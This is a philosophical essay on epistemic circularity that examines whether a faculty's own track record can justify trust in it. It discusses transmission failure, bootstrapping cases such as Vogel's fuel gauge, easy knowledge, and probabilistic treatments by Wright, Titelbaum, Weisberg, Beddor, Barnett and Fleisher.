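The contribution reading can allow for this. If Pollock is right about the two reports of rain, the argument from their agreement is a single argument that is stronger than the argument from either report. It depends on the speakers being independent, so it is weak if the listener has little reason to think they are. It does not depend on either speaker being very reliable, because two fairly unreliable people who agree independently may well be right.

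Induction calls for a similar distinction. Pollock concedes that a generalisation may be better justified than some of the observations behind it. For example, someone who has seen a hundred robins walk, a few of them only at dusk, may be more justified in believing that robins walk than in believing that a particular bird at dusk was walking. The poor observations do not limit how well justified the generalisation is, because the argument would still work without any one of them. But it does need the assumption that the observer can tell a robin from other birds. The contribution reading should therefore cover only what an argument needs. A track-record argument for perception does not need any particular one of its recorded successes, but it does need the eyesight used to record them all.

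### The handouts

The most direct challenge to the idea that a conclusion can be no better justified than its weakest presupposition comes from conclusions that are logically weaker than their premises. In 2005 the philosopher Ted Warfield described a speaker who counts 53 people in the audience and infers that 100 handouts will be enough. There are actually 52 people, but the speaker counted one of them twice because that person changed seats. The premise is false, but Warfield argues that the speaker still knows there are enough handouts.

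The case also shows that a conclusion can be more probable than its premise. Suppose the speaker's count is exactly right with a probability of 0.8 and is otherwise off by one or two. The claim that there are exactly 53 people then has a probability of 0.8, while the claim that there are no more than 100 is practically certain. For any premise A and conclusion C, the calculation is:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A)

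The first term is the chance that the premise and the conclusion are both true. It cannot exceed P(A), so the ceiling applies to it. The second term is the chance that the conclusion is true although the premise is false. For the handouts this is nearly 0.2, because a slightly wrong count makes no difference. Suppose instead that the number came from a machine that is right with probability 0.8, and that when it is wrong the audience could be any size from 1 to 1,000. The second term is then only 0.2 × 0.1, and the conclusion has a probability of 0.82.

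The second term also refutes the narrower version of the total reading, in which all the support for a belief depends on one weak presupposition. If the detective's only witness turned out to be colour-blind, the getaway car would still probably not be Jones's, because there are many cars and Jones owns only one. The total can exceed the probability of a presupposition whenever the conclusion could be true without it, and some tests of reliability can succeed for the same reason. It cannot do so when the conclusion can be true only if the presupposition is, as with the conclusion that the source one is relying on is reliable.

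The bare reading has no degrees, so it needs a different kind of test. Warfield's speaker counted with some care, so the false premise was probably justified. But Peter Murphy argued in *Justified Belief from Unjustified Belief* (2017) that people can also get justified beliefs from unjustified ones. To adapt the handout example, suppose the speaker knows from experience that they nearly always miscount a room by one or two. They are not justified in believing that there are exactly 53 people, but they carelessly believe it anyway and infer that 100 handouts will be enough. That conclusion still seems justified.

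A common reply is that the speaker also tacitly believes that there are about 53 people. This belief is true and justified, and it supports the conclusion, so the exact number is not needed. One point in favour of the reply is that the speaker would not worry about the handouts on learning that there were really 52 people. But this shows only that the speaker would then have had another reason for the conclusion, not that they are relying on that reason now. A speaker who had thought only of the number 53 would also seem just as justified.

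The reply always works if "what a belief rests on" means whatever evidence in fact supports the belief well. The bare reading would then avoid counterexamples, but only because nothing unjustified could count as something a belief rests on. If the phrase means the reasoning the person actually went through, the careless speaker is a plausible counterexample. The speaker's experience of counting the room supports the conclusion directly, without the belief about the exact number.

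### Long deductions

Joshua Schechter's *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure* (2013) describes someone who starts from a single justified belief and reaches a conclusion through an extremely long series of small deductions, all of them correct. Schechter argues that a person who knows that people sometimes make mistakes should still suspect an error somewhere, and should not believe the conclusion.

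If each of a thousand steps in a deduction has an independent 0.999 chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is about 0.37. The minimum rule puts the conclusion's justification at 0.999, assuming that the starting belief is at least that well justified. But if we replace the separate steps with a single presupposition, that the reasoner made no mistake anywhere, the rule gives 0.37. The reasoning and the evidence are the same in both cases, so the conclusion's justification cannot depend on whether we list the steps separately or together. The equality that Pollock defended must therefore be wrong for at least one of the two lists. Treating the weakest presupposition as only a ceiling on the conclusion's justification avoids this problem, because 0.37 is no higher than the weakest item on either list.

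Only the contribution reading is consistent with these cases, and it sets only an upper limit. If an argument depends on a premise, the support it gives its conclusion is at most as strong as the justification for that premise, and may be much weaker. The same limit applies to presuppositions if people need justification for what they presuppose. Pollock did not think that people need evidence about the lighting before trusting their eyes. If they also don't need prior evidence that their eyes are reliable, the limit may be higher than the lack of an outside check suggests.

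## If the principle holds, can a faculty's own record raise our trust in it?

If people need justification for what they presuppose as well as for their premises, the minimizing principle limits what Alston's track-record argument can achieve. Let R be the claim that perception is reliable.

1. Each premise of the argument reports that somebody formed a perceptual belief and that the belief was true.
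2. The justification for saying that the belief was true comes from perception, so it presupposes R.
3. By the minimizing principle, perception cannot make any of these premises better justified than R already is.
4. By the same principle, the argument gives its conclusion no more justification than its least justified premise has.
5. The conclusion is R.
6. Therefore, the argument gives R no more justification than R had to begin with.

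Suppose a person starts with a justification of 0.6 for R, the claim that perception is reliable. They check a hundred perceptual beliefs by looking again, and 97 turn out to be true. If they had used a trusted outside instrument, this score would leave little doubt about R. But they used perception, so each entry in the record has a justification of at most 0.6, and the argument can give R no more than that. The limit would still be 0.6 with 970 successes in 1,000, because the extra entries also presuppose R.

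This does not yet show that the person should stay at 0.6, since the argument seems to add to the justification they already had for R. But the record supports R only because of that earlier justification, so the two are not independent, and adding them together would count the same support twice.

### Transmission failure

Crispin Wright and Martin Davies reached a similar conclusion without assigning numbers. Justification transmits from a premise to a conclusion when the premise gives the conclusion support it would otherwise have lacked. They argue that some valid arguments fail to transmit justification even though their premises are justified.

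Wright (2022), in *Closure and Transmission Again*, imagines seeing that a town hall clock reads 10:51 and inferring that it is 10:51. From the reading and the time together, he then infers that the clock is accurate on this occasion. The conclusion follows, but it would be idiotic to find it reassuring about the clock.

The inference about the clock is in effect one entry in a track record. Repeating it every morning for a year would produce a perfect record but give no reason to trust the clock. In his earlier *Replies Part IV* (2012), Wright therefore argues that critics who attack the final induction, from many successes to general reliability, miss the main fault, which is already present in each entry.

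Wright (2003) holds in *Some Reflections on the Acquisition of Warrant by Inference* that justification fails to transmit from a premise to a conclusion when the evidence supports the premise only if you already have justification for the conclusion. Suppose Jessica and Jocelyn are identical twins, and you see a girl who looks just like Jessica. You infer that she is Jessica, and therefore that she is not Jocelyn. Her looks are good evidence that she is Jessica only if you already have reason to think she is not Jocelyn, perhaps because you know Jocelyn is out of town. You may be fully justified in believing she is not Jocelyn, but this justification comes from what you know about Jocelyn's travels.

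The same inference works with different evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) points out that if the girl's passport identifies her as Jessica, you can learn from it that she is not Jocelyn. Whether justification transmits therefore depends on the evidence for the premise as well as on the content of the premise and conclusion. Likewise, the same list of successes could support R if someone could check the entries without perception.

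Wright's condition applies to the track-record argument if perceptual beliefs are justified only for someone who already has justification for R. The derivation above needs the same assumption, but it shows only that the argument can contribute no more than 0.6, and a further point about double counting is needed to show that the argument adds nothing. If transmission fails, the argument contributes nothing, whether R starts at 0.6 or at 0.99.

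### Can a good result raise confidence in the method?

Wright comes closest to the minimizing principle in an example about measuring a garden water tank. Someone who works out the tank's capacity from the lengths of its sides relies on several conditions, such as a tape that does not stretch, straight sides and a steady hand. If repeated measurements of one edge agree, this is some evidence that the tape is stable, but only if the edge is stable too. Wright thinks it would be irrational to end up more confident that the tape is stable than that the edge is.

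He adds that the measurements can lower a person's confidence that all the conditions hold, for example if the readings vary widely, but cannot raise it. This cannot be right if degrees of confidence are probabilities. A person's confidence before a test must equal the average of their confidence after each possible result, weighted by that result's probability, so if a bad result would lower it, a good result must raise it.

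Suppose the person is 0.6 confident that all the conditions hold, and thinks there is a 0.2 chance of getting widely varying readings, which would lower that confidence to 0.1. Consistent readings must then raise it to 0.725, because 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.725 = 0.6.

Wright could follow Pollock and reply that justification does not behave like probability. He could also limit his claim to conditions that no possible result would call into question. The town clock's accuracy is one such condition, because we would have concluded by the same reasoning that the clock was accurate whatever time it showed. The same is true of Goldman's bowl and broom, but not of Alston's second look at the goldfinch.

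### Objections to Wright's condition

The most disputed example is G. E. Moore's 1939 argument. Moore held up his hands and reasoned that since he had hands, there was an external world. Wright and Davies think that justification fails to transmit here, because an experience of a hand is evidence of a hand only for someone who already has justification for accepting that there is an external world.

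The philosophers Tyler Burge and James Pryor disagree. On Pryor's view, known as dogmatism, seeming to see a hand justifies a person in believing there is a hand, if they have no reason to doubt it. They do not first need justification for believing in an external world, so Moore's argument can justify its conclusion. It will not persuade a sceptic, who distrusts the experience that supports the premise. Alston said much the same about the track-record argument.

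Roger White used probabilities to object to dogmatism. If Moore were a handless brain in a vat and a scientist were feeding him images of hands, he would have the same experience he has now. The experience therefore makes this hypothesis slightly more likely, so it can hardly justify him in rejecting it. But Wright points out that this argument works only when we would expect the evidence if the conclusion were false. If there were no external world, we would have no reason to expect an experience of hands. We would also have no reason to expect a second look to agree with the first if perception were unreliable, so White's argument does not show that Alston's record is useless.

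Nicholas Silins has argued that there are no genuine cases of transmission failure, and Wedgwood's (2011) account of inference in *Justified inference* also counts against them. On that account, someone who competently infers a conclusion from justified beliefs is always in a position to believe it with justification. Wright could accept this about the twins, since you are justified in believing that the girl is not Jocelyn. He denies only that the inference is what justifies you. Anyone who thinks the inference does justify you has to explain why the same kind of reasoning about the town clock looks so foolish.

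A different objection is that Wright's diagnosis covers too much. He wanted it to apply even when the premise is not inferred from evidence. A child at the zoo may recognise a zebra without reasoning from its stripes. Fred Dretske pointed out in 1970 that if the animal is a zebra, it is not a mule disguised as one. Yet it seems the child cannot tell by looking that it is not a disguised mule.

Wright's first attempt to extend the diagnosis to such cases ruled out too many inferences, as Brian McLaughlin objected. In an example from Jessica Brown, someone sees a fox in the garbage and infers that the animal is not a cat. The inference is good, but Wright's account implied that justification failed to transmit to its conclusion. He then restricted the account to possibilities that would undermine the method itself. The revised account still applies to disguised mules, which would make looking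 a bad way to identify zebras, but not to the fox case, because the presence of a cat does not make looking a bad way to identify foxes. This change does not help the track-record argument, because unreliable perception would undermine every perceptual check.

### Must reliabilists accept transmission failure?

Wright thinks that a simple reliabilist cannot allow for transmission failure. If looking is a reliable way to identify the animals in a particular zoo, then looking and validly deducing something from the result is reliable too. So the visitor can learn by looking that the zebras are not disguised mules. Wright takes this as an objection to reliabilism, though a reliabilist might see it as a reason to reject Wright's view instead.

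Smith (2009), in *Transmission failure explained*, gives an account that does not require people to have reasons for trusting their evidence. He starts from the idea that a belief is safe if it is true in every situation that is very similar to the actual one and in which the person has the same basis for it. The visitor's belief that the animals are not disguised mules is safe only because zoos hardly ever disguise mules. It would be just as safe if the visitor held it on faith, so the stripes contribute nothing to its safety. Evidence contributes to a belief's safety only if it is absent in the most similar situations in which the belief is false.

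By this test, Goldman's perfect score doesn't make his belief that his eyes are good any safer. Alston's record may contribute some safety, provided it would have been worse if perception had been unreliable.

Bondy argues in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure* that even reliabilists should reject all circular track records. He discusses Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who checks her fuel gauge only by reading it. She always finds that the tank is as full as the gauge indicates, and concludes that the gauge is reliable. If it is, a reliabilist seems committed to saying that her premises are justified and justify her conclusion. Bondy replies that tea-leaf readers and crystal gazers can compile equally good records in the same way. Using such records to judge whether a source is reliable is therefore an unreliable process, so it cannot justify Roxanne's conclusion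 even if her gauge works.

Hilary Kornblith described a version of Roxanne who somehow makes this kind of argument only about reliable sources. Bondy accepts that her conclusions would be justified, but he attributes this to her sensitivity to reliable sources rather than to the arguments. He compares her to the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, who could play well with a bad stick.

Bondy's argument depends on judging the process as a whole. A reliabilist could instead say that the tea-leaf reader's mistake is in the premises, most of which are false, and that the step from a good record to reliability is sound. Valid deduction from false premises can also lead to false conclusions, and nobody concludes that deduction is unreliable. So Bondy has not shown that every reliabilist must accept transmission failure. But a reliabilist who rejects it still has to explain what is wrong with Roxanne's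 reasoning, since she would have reached the same conclusion if the gauge had been broken.

### Where the derivation can fail

The derivation is most vulnerable at step 3, which assumes that R has to be justified and not merely true. McBride (2013) examines a similar principle about knowledge in *Immediate Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge*. According to this principle, formulated by Stewart Cohen, a source can give a person knowledge only if the person knows that the source is reliable. Alston and the reliabilists reject this kind of requirement because they think the source only has to be reliable. Pryor rejects it because he thinks it is enough to have no reason for doubt. On either view, someone could be well justified in believing that there is a goldfinch outside before having any justification for R, so R would not limit the entries in the record.

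Wright accepts this for young children, who have never considered whether their eyes work. But an adult who claims that a perceptual belief is justified cannot say they have no view about whether their eyes are working. Wright therefore suggests that an argument like Moore's might justify a belief but be useless for defending the claim that the belief is justified. If so, a track record might justify someone in trusting their eyes but be useless to a person who asks for proof that the eyes are reliable.

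Annalisa Coliva proposes that people must assume things like the existence of an external world, but that these assumptions neither have nor need justification. If the same is true of R, then R has no degree of justification that could limit the justification of anything else. Wright objects that if an assumption has nothing in its favour, results that depend on it are credible only on the condition that it is true. Coliva replies that some assumptions are part of what it means to investigate the world rationally.

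One can also accept step 3 and hold that R can end up higher than it began, because the derivation limits a single argument, not a person's total support for R. Wright describes a case in which a conclusion may gain support from evidence that needed its help. You try to count sheep that keep moving around in a pen, and you get 28. You would not trust this count by itself, but someone has told you that there are fewer than thirty sheep. Since the count fits what they said, it seems to strengthen your reasons for believing that there are fewer than thirty.

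Moretti and Piazza, in *When warrant transmits and when it doesn't*, doubt that such an unreliable count would justify anything, and they offer a more exact case. You are blindfolded and draw a ball from a box of nine black balls, seven red and four white. Five of the red balls and one of the white ones are heavy, and the rest are light. The probability that your ball is black or red is 16/20, or 0.8. You then feel that it is heavy, which rules out black and raises the probability that it is red to 5/6. The probability that it is black or red has therefore risen to about 0.83.

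Moretti and Piazza argue that this case meets Wright's condition even though the conclusion has gained support. They imagine you drawing instead from another box, in which only half the balls are black or red and most of the heavy ones are white. The conclusion would have had little justification to begin with, and the ball's weight would not have been evidence that it was red. But this may only show that both facts depend on which box you have. The ball's weight is evidence that it is red because of what is in the box, not because you already believed that it was black or red. The case is therefore a problem for one way of stating Wright's condition, but it does not show that a claim can gain support from evidence that truly depends on it.

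The derivation also assumes that the entries in the record depend on R, and not the reverse. McBride's discussion suggests a reason for caution. Someone who already knows that their eyes are good may still have perceptual beliefs whose justification does not depend on this knowledge, because they could have had the same justification without it. More radically, the entries and R may support each other. Wedgwood holds that a person's lasting beliefs are justified if and only if they are rationally coherent, and not just by accident. On such a view, R need not have a fixed amount of justification before the record can count. But a tea-leaf reader's beliefs about the future and about tea leaves may also fit together well, so coherence has to require more than a source's agreement with itself.

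### The dilemma about initial justification

Anyone who accepts the whole derivation faces a dilemma. Bondy states a version of it for circular arguments in general. Before a person consults the record, R either has some justification or has none. If it has none, then by step 3 no belief from the faculty has any either, and the record is a list of unjustified claims. If R has some justification, that justification came from somewhere other than the record, and the record cannot add to it.

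An earlier record does not help. A person of forty might trust their eyes because they worked well for the previous twenty years, but one can ask the same question about those years. Turning to another faculty only postpones the question, as in Sosna's example. Wright notes that every investigation into whether a method works relies on further conditions, so a demand to investigate each condition first would never end. His solution is entitlement, a right to rely on certain things without evidence for them.

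The derivation still applies even if people are entitled to trust perception, but how much the limit matters in practice depends on how much justification this entitlement provides. The limit hardly matters if R starts at 0.99, but if R starts at 0.6, no perceptual check can contribute more than 0.6 to any belief, however carefully a person looks.

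## Is it enough that the faculty is in fact reliable?

Perceptual checks face this limit only if people need justification for R, the claim that perception is reliable. Externalists deny that people need it, because they think R only has to be true.

This reply is easy to follow given reliabilism, the theory that beliefs from reliable sources are justified. Suppose perception, introspection, deduction and induction are all reliable.

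1. An observer looks out and believes that there is a goldfinch. Perception caused this belief, so it is justified.
2. The observer also believes that they formed the first belief by looking. Introspection caused this one, so it is justified too.
3. From these two beliefs the observer deduces that perception was right on this occasion.
4. After many such occasions, the observer infers by induction that perception is reliable, and this belief is also justified.

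The observer did not need justification for R at any of the first three steps. In the earlier example, a hundred perceptual checks could not raise someone's justification for R above the 0.6 they began with. If the externalist is right, each check might be justified to 0.95 even for a person who began with no justification for R, and a long record of checks could then justify R to a high degree. An externalist can therefore keep the minimizing principle for premises but must reject it for presuppositions.

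### The crystal ball

Alston accepts this reasoning, but he complained in 1993 that it offers "a stone instead of bread". The argument works only if perception is in fact reliable, and one could say the same of any source. If crystal-ball gazing is reliable, gazers can use its record to show that it is. People who ask whether a source is reliable want to distinguish the sources they can reasonably trust from the others, and a claim that is true of every source does not help them do that.

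This complaint seems to take back what Alston had granted. If perception is reliable, the argument justifies R itself, not just the claim that R could be justified if it were true. But his two remarks are consistent if one is about justifying R and the other about convincing someone who doubts it. At most, Alston can convince the doubter that if perception is reliable, its record can show this.

Richard Fumerton thought that using a faculty to support its own reliability fails to justify the belief, as well as failing to convince. "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!" he wrote in 1995, and he said the same about memory and induction. He argued that reliabilists have no principled way to rule out such justification. If a source's reliability is enough to justify beliefs about goldfinches, it should also be enough to justify beliefs about the source itself. Fumerton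 found this result absurd and concluded that externalism is false.

In *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity*, Fleisher illustrates the protest with a fortune teller, Al. When a sceptical friend asks Al why he trusts his crystal ball, he looks into it and learns that crystal-ball gazing is reliable. Al tells his friend that this belief is justified as long as the ball is reliable, and cites what he just saw in the ball as evidence that it is. A reliabilist can say Al's belief is unjustified because crystal balls do not work. But Al's reasoning has the same form as that of a person who trusts their eyesight on the evidence of their eyesight.

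Beddor (2026) defends the externalist reply in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*. A sceptic who says that people cannot be justified in believing they are sitting in a chair means that they could not be justified no matter what the world was like. Reliabilism describes how they could be justified, so the sceptic has to show that reliabilism is false or that the senses are unreliable. Beddor answers the complaint that people cannot tell whether their senses are reliable by arguing that some process also produced their belief that the senses are reliable, perhaps one that draws on remembered successes. If that process is reliable, the belief is justified, and in that sense they can tell. Beddor admits that this is unlikely to convince a sceptic.

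### Roxanne's fuel gauge

In 2000, Vogel introduced Roxanne, the driver who checks her fuel gauge only by reading it. He wanted to show that reliabilism makes it far too easy to be justified in thinking a source reliable. Her gauge is in fact reliable, but she knows nothing about it or similar gauges, and she automatically believes whatever it reads.

On Monday Roxanne sees that the gauge reads "full" and believes the tank is full. From these two beliefs she deduces that the gauge is right today. On Tuesday the gauge reads "half", she believes the tank is half full, and she deduces that the gauge is right again. After many days she has a long list of correct readings and infers from it that the gauge is reliable.

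A reliabilist seems to have no objection to any of this, since the driver's eyes, the gauge, deduction and induction are all reliable. Yet the driver has never checked the gauge against a dipstick or the amount of fuel she bought. Vogel calls her procedure bootstrapping and concludes that any theory that approves of it is wrong.

The case does not need the final induction. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, supposes that Roxanne already knows that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. She can then deduce from a single glance that it is always right.

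### Easy knowledge

In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the problem arises for anyone, reliabilist or not, who rejects his principle that a source can give a person knowledge only if the person knows the source is reliable. Rejecting the principle allows what Cohen calls basic knowledge, which comes from a source that the person does not yet know to be reliable. People could then use their basic knowledge to learn that the source is reliable, and Cohen thinks this would make knowledge of its reliability too easy to get.

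Evidentialists, for example, hold that a belief is justified if the person's evidence supports it, whatever caused it. Suppose an evidentialist says that a person can know a card is red just because it looks red, even if they don't know that looks are a good guide to colour. The person turns over a card that looks red and concludes that it is red. Since it looked red and was red, they count one success for their colour vision. The next card looks blue, and they count another. After fifty cards they have a perfect score and conclude that their colour vision is reliable. They have followed their evidence at every step, but a colour-blind person using this method would have got the same score.

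Accepting Cohen's principle does not avoid this result, because the principle does not say which knowledge has to come first. A coherentist, who thinks beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, could say that Roxanne comes to know the tank levels and the gauge's reliability at the same time. James Van Cleve objects that she would reach this knowledge by exactly the same steps as before, so it would be just as easy. Jackson therefore argues in *How to Formulate Arguments from Easy Knowledge* that the problem has to be stated in terms of what a person must know before they can know something else.

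Ernest Sosa's theory has the same problem. Sosa distinguishes animal knowledge, which needs only a true and reliably formed belief, from reflective knowledge, which also needs a coherent view of why one's sources are reliable. Roxanne would start with animal knowledge of the tank levels and infer that the gauge is reliable. That would give her the view of her sources that reflective knowledge requires, although she has not checked anything.

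A stricter principle would say that people must know a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it. This would block Roxanne's reasoning, but it might also block everyone else's, since people have to trust some source to find out that any source is reliable. Philosophers call this ancient difficulty the problem of the criterion. Van Cleve thinks that people must choose between easy knowledge and scepticism, and he chooses easy knowledge. He is one of the few philosophers who accept that even Roxanne's conclusion is justified. Most of the others have tried to explain what is wrong with her reasoning without giving up ordinary perceptual knowledge.

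### Doubters and doubts

Roxanne's argument may be sound but useless for persuasion. Peter Markie, who defends basic knowledge in *Easy knowledge* (2005), and James Pryor both think this is what is wrong with circular arguments. But many good arguments justify their conclusions even though they fail to persuade people who reject their premises.

This explanation doesn't fit the story, because nobody in it doubts the gauge. Roxanne is not trying to persuade anyone, and her reasoning looks worthless even when she does it alone in her car.

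Michael Bergmann holds that circularity is harmful when someone doubts the source of their beliefs, but can be harmless when they have no such doubt. Suppose someone believes that their colour vision is unreliable, or has thought about it and cannot decide. This doubt is a defeater, which removes their justification for believing that a particular card is red. They cannot regain that justification by counting the times their colour vision was right, because they would be relying on the same colour beliefs that the doubt has undermined.

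This seems right about the person who doubts, but Roxanne does not doubt her gauge. She has no information about it, so Bergmann's distinction gives no reason to think her circularity is harmful. The distinction also has an awkward consequence for people who want to check themselves. Someone who has never thought about whether their eyes are reliable could use a track record to learn that they are, but someone who wonders about it and suspends judgement could not learn it from the same record.

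### Investigations that cannot fail

Titelbaum thinks that the trouble lies in the fact that Roxanne's procedure could never have counted against her gauge. Whatever the needle showed, she would have concluded that it was right. He calls an investigation of a claim "no-lose" for a person when three conditions hold:

- Beforehand, the person is not justified in believing the claim.
- They know that the investigation will not justify them in rejecting it.
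- They know that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify them in believing it.

In Titelbaum's example, a king of England hears a rumour that Giacomo, a visiting Italian jester, is a ladies' man. The king knows the rumour comes from an unreliable source. To settle the matter, he orders Giacomo to spend the evening describing his conquests, telling true stories if he is a ladies' man and making up convincing ones if he is not. The penalty for disobedience is death, so the king knows he will hear such stories either way.

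Giacomo is in fact a ladies' man, and every story he tells is true. If the king were justified in believing each story, he could conclude that the rumour was correct. Titelbaum finds this absurd, because the king ordered the evidence himself. In another version, the king is called away and later asks an earl whether the jester told many such stories. The king already knows the exact words the earl will use to say yes. It would be strange if he could gain justification by having the conversation.

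Vogel had considered this diagnosis and was not convinced. He pointed out that when people ask themselves whether they are conscious, they can never find that they are not, yet they surely know that they are. Titelbaum replies that this investigation does not meet the first condition for being no-lose, because anyone able to ask the question is already justified in believing they are conscious.

The ban on no-lose investigations is a particular problem for externalists. Suppose Roxanne could always tell when she lacked justification for believing that her gauge was reliable. She knows that if the gauge were reliable, her procedure would justify her in believing so. If she finished the procedure and found that she still lacked justification, she could infer that the gauge was faulty, so the investigation could count against the gauge. But reliabilists deny that people can always tell whether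 their beliefs are justified. Titelbaum suggests that anyone who rejects both scepticism and no-lose investigations must either give up externalism or deny that people are always justified in believing what follows from their justified beliefs.

One advantage of this diagnosis is that it faults Roxanne but not Alston, whose second look at the goldfinch could have contradicted the first. But as Fleisher points out, the ban does not apply to Al, because the crystal ball's answer might have been that it was unreliable, and Al's investigation still seems no better than Roxanne's. The ban also doesn't settle which of her beliefs Roxanne should give up.

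### Feedback

Jonathan Weisberg (2010) explains more specifically where she goes wrong. Suppose a person has seen a hundred ravens, all black, and infers that the next one will be black too. They then add this unseen raven to their evidence, and with 101 black ravens they are a little more confident about the one after that. By repeating this, they could become as confident as they liked without looking at another bird. Under Weisberg's No Feedback rule, conclusions drawn from a person's evidence may not be used to support a further claim more strongly than the evidence itself does.

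Roxanne breaks this rule. Her only evidence is a series of readings, such as "full", "half" and "full" again, which do not by themselves suggest that the gauge is reliable. She infers from the readings how much fuel was in the tank, then uses those levels to show that the readings were correct.

A variant of the case counts in favour of Weisberg's approach. Charlie knows that his gauge is reliable, so he meets even Cohen's requirement. But he follows Roxanne's procedure, finds no errors, and concludes that the gauge is almost perfect. His reasoning is no better than Roxanne's, although he was entitled to trust his gauge.

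In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor derives Weisberg's rule from a more general one. Bayesians hold that after learning something, a person's confidence in a claim should equal their earlier confidence in it on the supposition of what they have learned. If Roxanne learns only the readings, then

confidence on Saturday that the gauge is reliable = confidence on Sunday that it is reliable, given the week's readings

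where Sunday is the day before she started. Her beliefs about the tank do not appear on the right-hand side, so they cannot raise her confidence beyond what the readings support.

Beddor also argues that reliabilists can accept this criticism of Roxanne. He measures the reliability of a method for changing one's confidence by the average accuracy its results would have across situations relevantly similar to the person's own. He shows that for someone whose starting confidence is as reliable as possible, the Bayesian rule is the most reliable method. The proof assumes that everything the person learns is true and that they can tell what they have learned. So when Roxanne departs from the rule, she falls short by the reliabilist's own standard.

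The derivation assumes that Roxanne's evidence consists only of the readings. This is plausible for a fuel gauge, but what counts as evidence in perception is much less clear. The rule allows an observer to use the presence of a goldfinch outside to support the reliability of their eyesight if their evidence is that the goldfinch is there, as some externalists would say, but not if their evidence is that there seems to be one. No Feedback has a similar gap, because it covers only beliefs inferred from other beliefs, and many philosophers deny that people infer what they see.

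Beddor's standard also allows another form of easy knowledge. Suppose Roxanne's gauge works in every situation relevantly similar to her own. Her most reliable starting point would then be complete confidence in the gauge, since this would be accurate in all of those situations. An ideal reasoner by this standard would not need to bootstrap, because they would already be certain that the gauge works before looking at it.

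### Trusting the gauge at all

Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that any objection to Roxanne's reasoning must apply before her final inference. If she is justified in believing that the tank is full and that the gauge reads "full", she can hardly remain undecided about whether the gauge is right today, since this follows from what she already believes.

The small risks of error don't add up quickly enough to stop her either. A gauge that is right 99.9% of the time has about a 99% chance of being right ten days in a row, so someone who may trust each reading may also believe that all ten were correct. A broken gauge that showed one of five readings at random would be right ten times in a row only about once in ten million attempts. If Roxanne is justified in believing that her gauge was right on all ten days, she would be unreasonable to stay undecided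 about whether it is reliable.

Barnett concludes that Roxanne's mistake came on the first day. In his view, people are justified in trusting a source on any matter only if they already have justification for thinking it reliable. Roxanne had none, so she should not have believed the tank was full. On this account, asking a questionable source about itself is not especially wrong, because one should not yet trust its answers to other questions either.

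This does not explain what is wrong with Charlie, who had good reason to trust his gauge. Barnett therefore proposes a more exact rule. In ordinary cases, a person's confidence in what a source reports should equal the source's expected reliability, which is the average of its possible levels of reliability, weighted by how likely each is.

Suppose a barometer is equally likely to be 95% or 100% reliable. Its expected reliability is 97.5%, so its owner should be 97.5% confident in each reading. Over a hundred daily readings, they should expect an average of 2.5 mistakes, halfway between the five expected from the worse barometer and the zero expected from the perfect one. The readings alone therefore give no reason to favour either possibility. The owner could infer a perfect record from them only by being certain of each one, which is more confidence than is justified.

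### Raymond and the knight

Barnett tests this account on a source that vouches for itself directly. Raymond is visiting an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He meets an islander, has no idea which kind he is, and asks him whether he is a knight. The islander, who is in fact a knight, says yes, and Raymond believes him.

Suppose there are twelve islanders, four knights, four knaves and four fools, and Raymond is equally likely to have met any of them. All four knights would say yes truthfully, while all four knaves and, on average, two of the fools would say yes falsely. Four of the ten who say yes are knights, so a yes raises the chance that Raymond has met a knight from 1/3 to 2/5.

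But it raises the chance that he has met a knave by the same amount. The islander's expected reliability was 1/2 before he spoke and is still 1/2 afterwards. If Raymond now asks him the way to the harbour, Raymond should trust the answer no more than he would have before the islander spoke. Barnett shows that this holds for any source that is equally likely to be always right, right half the time or always wrong.

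The result is different if there are no knaves. Carol visits an island where half the people are knights and half are fools. An islander tells her that he is a knight. All the knights and half the fools would say this, so his statement is evidence that he is a knight. It raises the chance from 1/2 to 2/3.

His claim to be a knight is still weaker evidence than his claim that another islander is a knight, which has a 3/4 chance of being right. When a fool is wrong about other people, he sometimes calls a fool a knight and sometimes calls a knight a fool, but his only possible mistake about himself is to say that he is a knight. False claims are therefore more common among islanders who vouch for themselves than among those who vouch for others.

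Barnett applies the lesson to Descartes's attempt to support reason by reasoning. Keith DeRose had defended the attempt on the grounds that reason might have turned out to undermine itself, so if it supports itself instead, that may be worth something. Barnett replies that it is worth nothing against the possibility that most worried Descartes, that a powerful deceiver had made his reason go wrong systematically. A faculty corrupted in this way would also support its own reliability, just as a knave says that he is a knight.

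If Barnett's requirement applied to people's own eyes and memories, they would need justification for trusting them before using them, and scepticism would threaten again. Barnett suggests that it applies only to external sources, such as gauges and other people. People may be justified in relying on their own faculties without first having reason to think them reliable. If so, he sees no further objection to using those faculties to check their own reliability.

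This avoids scepticism, but it seems to allow too much. Goldman's bowl and broom involve only a person's own eyes, with no gauge or informant. Yet counting each glance as a success for eyesight seems as bad as Roxanne's reasoning. If it is bad, such reasoning has some fault other than trusting an external source too early.

### Testing one method against another

In *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity*, Fleisher argues that a belief is justified only if the method that produced it is reliable, as reliabilism requires, and has also agreed often enough with the person's other methods. The proposal applies to faculties and instruments alike. Fleisher supports the added condition with the example of crystal balls, which people reject because a ball predicts a meeting with a beautiful stranger this week and no stranger appears, not because of how gazers reason.

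Two methods agree when they produce the same belief, or beliefs that support each other, about how things are at a given time. For example, a person may see a brick wall in dim light and then feel something hard and rough. The test must have happened, but the person need not have set it up on purpose or remember it, so young children can meet the condition.

Roxanne does not meet it, because she has never compared her gauge with anything else. On this view, she is not even justified in believing that the tank is full. Ordinary drivers usually are, since they notice how much fuel the car takes when the gauge reads "half", and they would find out if the tank ran dry while the gauge still read "full". Roxanne's gauge would have passed such a test, but that is not enough to justify her belief. If it were, every reliable gauge would qualify, and she could bootstrap as before.

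Al does not meet the condition either, and he would not meet it even if crystal balls worked. This is an advantage over saying only that Al starts from a false belief, because his reasoning seems bad in itself and would still be bad if the ball happened to be right.

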